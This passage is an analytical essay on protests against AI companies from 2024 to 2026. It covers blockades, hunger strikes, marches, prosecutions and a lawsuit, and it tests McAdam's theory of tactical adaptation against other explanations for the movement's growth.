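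The offices were closed for the weekend, so the chain kept few people from working. OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business*. The protesters refused. Police arrested three of them and cut the chain, and prosecutions followed. OpenAI had no comment, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

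These blockades were new to protest against AI, but there is little evidence that they were new to the police. The officers' offer to let protesters use the pavement resembles Laurie Pritchett's restraint in Albany. OpenAI had to make a phone call, and a chain blocked some access for part of a Saturday. In McAdam's terms, the opponents had already adapted before the protesters began using the tactic, and the protesters gained publicity but hardly any leverage.

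Unlike the sit-ins, the blockades also didn't spread, and stayed at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Stop AI's demand may have been part of the reason. A store owner could end a sit-in by serving Black customers, but OpenAI could meet Stop AI's demand only by closing down.

### The Google DeepMind protest and the hunger strikes

PauseAI made a more limited demand at Google DeepMind's London office on June 30, 2025. Google had promised at the Seoul summit to test its models rigorously and be open about the results, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. The report it published a month later did not mention outside testing. In *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), PauseAI asked the company to define "deployment" clearly, set a timetable for safety reports and name the outside bodies that tested each model. PauseAI called the protest its biggest yet.

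Google could have met these demands without halting any research, and refusing them meant being seen to break its own promise. The marching and placards were familiar, but the accusation gave politicians something specific to support. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in August, 60 British lawmakers signed a PauseAI letter making the same complaint. The protest had not settled the matter, but the campaign had found allies in Parliament, which resembles the division of labour that Biggs and Andrews found between student protesters and established organisations.

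On September 1 Reichstadter, who had left Stop AI in August, began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. He took vitamins and electrolytes but no calories, and called on the company's management, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions", as The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind that lasted about a week. In all, a handful of people went on hunger strike in the San Francisco area, Britain and India.

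Trazzi had found a one-day PauseAI protest too easy to ignore, and thought activists had to put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". He wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to promise to release no more frontier models if the other leading companies also stopped, according to Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025). A company that pauses alone risks losing business to its rivals, as the chain stores in Austin feared they would if they desegregated alone. Making the promise conditional would avoid this problem.

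Neither company publicly answered the strikers. Hunger strikes were new to this movement and perhaps to these companies, but even an unprepared company could respond effectively by doing nothing, because the strikes did not block work or require the police to act. Their main potential was to influence employees, whose labour the companies need. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, Trazzi later wrote that DeepMind staff had supported him internally, but this is his own account, and the support did not lead to a walkout. The tactic spread from San Francisco to London within days, faster than the blockades had, probably because one person could do it alone.

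Different people used different methods at the same time, and Stop AI itself moved back and forth between blockades and lawful pickets, so the sequence was not one movement growing steadily more confrontational.

| Period | Letters and statements | Lawful demonstrations | Blockades and hunger strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | FLI's pause letter | PauseAI in Brussels, London and elsewhere | |
| 2024 | FLI and others write to world leaders about several global threats, including AI | PauseAI at OpenAI, then in thirteen countries | Stop AI blocks a road and an entrance at OpenAI |
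| January to June 2025 | | Stop AI pickets OpenAI in January and April; PauseAI protests before the Paris summit and at DeepMind | Stop AI chains OpenAI's doors |
| July to October 2025 | PauseAI's letter to Hassabis; FLI's statement against superintelligence | Stop AI pickets OpenAI in July | Hunger strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind |

In its 2025 statement, FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement has gathered 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter. Open letters, the oldest tactic, were still attracting supporters after blockades and hunger strikes had begun.

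### The dispute over building a mass movement

In 2025 people worried about AI also disagreed about whether to build a mass movement. Most had tried to influence companies and governments from inside, through research jobs and policy work. In a report that year, Social Change Lab called this approach "slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". It argued that social movements could press companies and politicians to be as cautious as the public wanted. The reversal of Biden's order supported its case by showing how easily a new government could undo what insiders had won.

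The Waging Nonviolence analysis lists five things a movement needs: grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources, and political opportunities. Two of these correspond to McAdam's conditions. The author thought AI protest was short of all five. People were more infatuated with AI tools than afraid of them, and complaints about jobs, surveillance and extinction remained separate. A disaster could change this quickly, but the author argued that such events mostly amplify existing movements, so activists should organise beforehand, even if their early protests achieve little.

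In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a mass movement would backfire. Such a movement needs a simple, lasting demand, and he thinks useful AI policy changes too fast for one. Stop AI's proposal illustrates the difficulty. The group would ban models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, but it expects better algorithms to make that limit obsolete and also proposes one ten trillion times lower. Leicht also warns that a movement has no clear way to tell when to change course, because it cannot track extinction risk as road safety campaigners track deaths. Campaigners with simpler grievances about jobs or big technology companies could then take over the movement.

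Felix de Simone of PauseAI US responded to this kind of worry by saying that the group welcomes people with any concern about AI, provided they support its proposed solution. This policy keeps the demand fixed, but it does not answer Leicht's objection that the right demand may change. Cathy Rogers, a co-author of the Social Change Lab report, thought experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complex issues. She suggested that groups with different concerns could meet regularly to agree on a common aim.

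Leicht also argues that organisers could spoil support that already exists. In the summer of 2025, 99 US senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. He believes they did so because opposition to the ban looked genuine, and that lawmakers would have discounted it if funders had visibly organised it. Supporters of a movement told him that votes count no matter who mobilised them. He answered that politicians care less about a few thousand activists than about the wider mood they seem to represent. The Senate vote shows that public opposition can matter without a mass protest movement. But visible organisation does not always destroy credibility, since the civil rights movement was carefully organised and funded from outside, and its organisers still won major laws.

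The two sides disagreed most directly about radicals. Rogers cited Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular. According to Social Change Lab's research, they still drew attention to home insulation and helped more moderate groups win policy changes. She accepted that violence could damage a whole movement. Leicht agreed that radicals can help moderates, but only when the public can clearly tell them apart. PauseAI and Stop AI had similar names, and Kirchner had helped organise a PauseAI protest outside OpenAI in February 2024, so an outsider could easily confuse the two groups.

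## Prosecutions, security measures and larger marches, November 2025 to December 2026

By late 2025, the people who had blocked OpenAI's doors faced criminal charges. Wynd Kaufmyn, a lead organiser of Stop AI, was the group's first member to stand trial in San Francisco, over the chaining of OpenAI's headquarters on February 22, 2025. She faced up to a year in jail, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

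Stop AI had planned to return to the same gate after each arrest. A stay-away order, one of the measures used against the group, makes this much harder. It bars a defendant from a named place, so police can arrest the defendant for being there, before any obstruction begins.

The activists had also hoped to win in court. Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to use the necessity defence and subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify about the dangers of AI. In California this defence requires, among other things, an emergency and the lack of an adequate legal alternative. Altman had once described the worst outcome of AI as "lights out for all of us", which might have helped to show an emergency but would not have shown the lack of a legal alternative, since PauseAI was campaigning lawfully on the same issue.

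A court quashed the subpoena in December 2025, though Kaufmyn hoped to reissue it. In June 2026 a jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The necessity defence therefore failed, either because the judge kept it from the jury or because the jurors rejected it.

Kaufmyn's sentence was 14 days, or about a week after time already served, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). She had expected about 30 days and said she was "not worried at all", so the sentence probably did little to deter her. It may have done more to limit publicity, because a long sentence for a woman in her late sixties would have made a bigger story. Before her trial, only about 20 Stop AI members came to a press conference, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to attend in response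 to the group's press release.

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI, according to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Gazetteer SF reports that Sam Kirchner, the group's co-founder, disappeared after police warned that he was a potentially violent threat to OpenAI. The warning was an allegation, and Stop AI's arrests had been for non-violent protest. Because the lockdown was a response to possible violence, it is not evidence that OpenAI had adapted to blockades. But it could make later protesters look like security risks, the confusion between moderates and radicals that Leicht had feared.

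Company policies can also change for reasons unrelated to protest. Marchers in 2026 complained that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause under certain conditions, and that OpenAI had weakened its safety commitments while restructuring. If they were right, these were more likely commercial decisions than attempts to counter a few hundred activists. Google gave Britain's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after 60 lawmakers signed PauseAI's letter, which may have been a concession. PauseAI UK points to this access in *One year of PauseAI UK*, but Google may have planned it anyway.

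### How the targets of AI campaigns respond

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 disputes over AI, from exam grading in Britain to data centres in the American Midwest. It sorts the targets' responses into six kinds: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting who could challenge them and where, defending the system as the right choice, withholding information, and making small, slow concessions.

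One pair of cases, both at Google, comes close to tactical adaptation. Employees had helped end the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme. When they later protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, they had less leverage because the contract's terms prevented Google from withdrawing its services. Pi and colleagues do not show that Google accepted these terms because of the Maven protests.

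Challengers adapted too. Idaho cut people's Medicaid budgets using a formula it called a trade secret. Because the plaintiffs could not examine the formula, they argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a court-ordered replacement. The state had still not fully introduced the replacement when Pi and colleagues wrote, some fourteen years after the dispute began.

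The 2023 pause letter was also among the 43 cases. Pi and colleagues argue that it failed because the harm lay in the future and the demand threatened the industry's whole commercial direction. By contrast, British officials quickly withdrew an algorithm for grading A-levels, the exams taken at the end of school, because it had already harmed students and an easy alternative existed. On this view, AI companies did not need to learn how to counter the letter, because ignoring it hurt their business less than agreeing to it would have.

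The study has limits as a test of McAdam's theory. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented disputes and could record only publicly visible responses. Their six categories do not include silence, which was how Anthropic and Google DeepMind had responded to the hunger strikers.

### The marches of 2026

On February 28, 2026, PauseAI UK and several other groups marched through the King's Cross area of London, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI had billed it as the first coalition march of AI activist groups. According to PauseAI (2026), the marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support one in principle.

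The main partner was Pull the Plug, a new British group concerned with the harm AI already does. One of its founders, Frieda Lurken, had also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public deliberate on an issue, to make binding decisions about AI. After the march, participants held their own assembly and discussed their fears in small groups. Combining a march with an assembly fits Wang's finding that new combinations of tactics are more common where different movements meet, although neither tactic was new.

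On March 21 a San Francisco march under the banner "Stop the AI Race" went from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. The marchers asked each company to pause if all the other leading developers did the same, and none of the companies responded publicly, according to *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (Dada, 2026). One of the groups taking part, QuitGPT, reported millions of pledges to use AI tools less or not at all. A boycott on that scale could give protesters the kind of leverage bus passengers had in Montgomery, but the pledges don't show how many people cancelled subscriptions, and some of those who signed may never have paid for one.

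Public attention rose sharply in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Days later, protesters gathered outside Downing Street to demand tougher controls on AI. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates the protest to Wednesday, September 16, while Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) places it on the Tuesday. On September 17, activists also rallied outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). None of these reports gives a reliable count of the protesters.

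A broader American coalition followed on October 20 with a nationwide walkout to demand a freeze on AI development and action by Congress. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions, organised the walkout. Activists held rallies across 50 cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). A walkout can create leverage if enough people leave work, but only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco.

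Other organisations turned to the courts. On November 12 the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' own warnings. Kaufmyn had wanted to use similar warnings to defend a blockade. Suing carries no risk of arrest, and a court order could halt development, which chaining a door could not.

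A few days after the lawsuit, protesters outside OpenAI called for a brake on the AI race, according to Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026). On November 21, PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters in London to Downing Street to demand an international treaty that would pause training of the most advanced models, according to Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*.

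Two weeks later Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led another march to Downing Street from the same starting point. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* called for democratic oversight and raised concerns including misinformation, surveillance and data centres. It invited climate, anti-racist, trade union and student blocs. Religious environmentalists joined the march, according to Green Christian's *March Against The Machines* (2026). Police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon, according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026). On the same day PauseAI's Swedish branch demonstrated in Stockholm for a pause in AI development, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026).

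### How fast the marches grew

The attendance figures for these protests come from organisers and reporters, who did not all count the same way. For November 21, Anadolu's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* gives only "hundreds".

| Date in 2026 | Place | Organisers | Size and who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | More than 300 (PauseAI); about 300 at the peak (Transformer); 500 over the whole day (Pull the Plug) |
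| March 21 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 (Dada) |
| October 20 | San Francisco, as part of the national walkout | Irreplaceable | About two dozen (KQED) |
| November 21 | London | PauseAI UK | About 1,000 (Ciudad CCS and Mills); hundreds (Anadolu) |
| December 5 | London | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion | Hundreds (Mills) |
| December 5 | Stockholm | PauseAI's Swedish branch | Several hundred (Techkoll, citing the news site Omni) |

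For February, 300 is the best figure to compare with other marches, because Pull the Plug's 500 includes people who came only to the assembly. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) recalled "thousands", far more than the organisers claimed. The November figure of 1,000 is less reliable, because neither report that gives it explains who counted. "Hundreds" could mean a crowd just short of 1,000 or a much smaller one.

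The two London marches were 266 days, or about 8.7 months, apart. If attendance grew at a steady rate from 300 people in February to 1,000 at the second march, it doubled about 1.74 times, or once every 5.0 months. The doubling time would be 8.7 months if 500 people marched in February, and 3.8 months with a deliberately low figure of 200.

In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group claimed that attendance at its protests had doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, a crowd of 300 would have grown to about 710 by November. A crowd of 1,000 would then be 40 per cent larger than expected, which might suggest that something had sped up the growth. But a crowd of 500 would have grown to about 1,190, so 1,000 would be smaller than expected. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, has cautioned against treating seven months as a precise number.

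Another weakness of the comparison is that the February march was a joint event. PauseAI UK says its supporters and Pull the Plug's came in equal numbers. If only half of the 300 were there for PauseAI, its own following doubled every 3.2 months. Two marches are also too few to show whether support grew steadily or jumped in September.

### Testing the theory against other explanations

McAdam's theory predicts that blockades should become rarer once opponents have an effective response. Stop AI's known blockades at OpenAI took place between September 2024 and February 2025. If the group then stopped blocking doors, the arrests and charges may have contributed, but Kaufmyn's conviction came too late to be the cause.

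Stop AI also had problems unrelated to the courts. Kirchner had disappeared, and Gazetteer SF described a group with little online presence whose organisers were hard to reach. When only a few people are willing to be arrested, losing one or two can end a tactic. There were also too few blockades to distinguish a real decline from an ordinary gap between blockades.

Tactical innovation explains the autumn growth poorly. The largest march followed a familiar route to the prime minister's door, with placards and speeches, and police had no difficulty with it. The less familiar tactics, such as the boycott pledges and the lawsuit, did not require anyone to march. They may have attracted attention and recruits, but the reports of the marches do not show this.

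The insiders' warnings fit the timing better. Miller told Foot that PauseAI UK had grown fairly steadily for three years "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed", and he credited Coxon. Tens of thousands of people signed up within days. They had heard people who worked on AI confirm what the protesters had been saying, but they had not seen the successful new form of protest that McAdam's account would lead us to expect. Their response is closer to cognitive liberation, or to McAdam's later argument about perceived threats. The warnings may also have widened political opportunity. Louise Haigh, a senior British minister, said that week that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of those developing AI.

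But signing up takes little effort, and only a small fraction of those people marched in November. The movement was also growing before Coxon resigned, so his warning could have accelerated its growth but could not have started it. Transformer reported that a PauseAI protest in the summer of 2025 had drawn only a few dozen people, so attendance had already risen several times over by February. Irreplaceable launched in August, also before his resignation.

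Broader coalitions may explain the increase up to February, when PauseAI marched with Pull the Plug for the first time. They explain the November turnout less well, because PauseAI UK appears to have attracted a larger crowd on its own than the wider coalition did on December 5. However, some supporters may not have wanted to march twice in two weeks.

Faster AI progress could explain all of this, since it gives insiders more to warn about and outsiders more to fear. A 33-year-old at the November march told a reporter that the companies' systems were now "flying into the stratosphere" and also mentioned experts' warnings, according to Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, so these remarks support both progress and warnings as explanations. Yet people in San Francisco had seen the same progress and heard the same warnings, and only two dozen came to OpenAI's office in October. The difference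 in turnout may be partly because the walkout was on a Tuesday and the London march on a Saturday, but local organisation probably mattered too. Miller has said that turnout depends heavily on how much work the organisers put in.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need a record of AI protests in many cities, starting well before the first blockade and including weeks without protests. Each entry would need the date, place, organisers, demands, tactic and attendance, with the source and counting method for the attendance figure so that peak counts are not compared with daily totals. Entries for blockades would also need to show how long the obstruction lasted and what it cost the company.

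Researchers need equally detailed records of when police, prosecutors, courts and companies responded, what they did, and whether the tactic achieved less afterwards. If adaptation drives the pace of protest, blockades should decline first in cities where courts punish them or bar activists from returning, while lawful marches continue. Researchers would also have to track how many activists were still available, or they could credit opponents with a decline that happened because the group fell apart.

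Finally, the record would need the dates of insiders' warnings, major AI releases and new alliances, and the number of staff and volunteers in each group. If a warning caused a surge, turnout should rise within weeks in many cities, whatever tactics local groups used. If a new tactic caused it, protest should grow first where activists adopted the tactic, then in places connected to them by news coverage or personal contacts.
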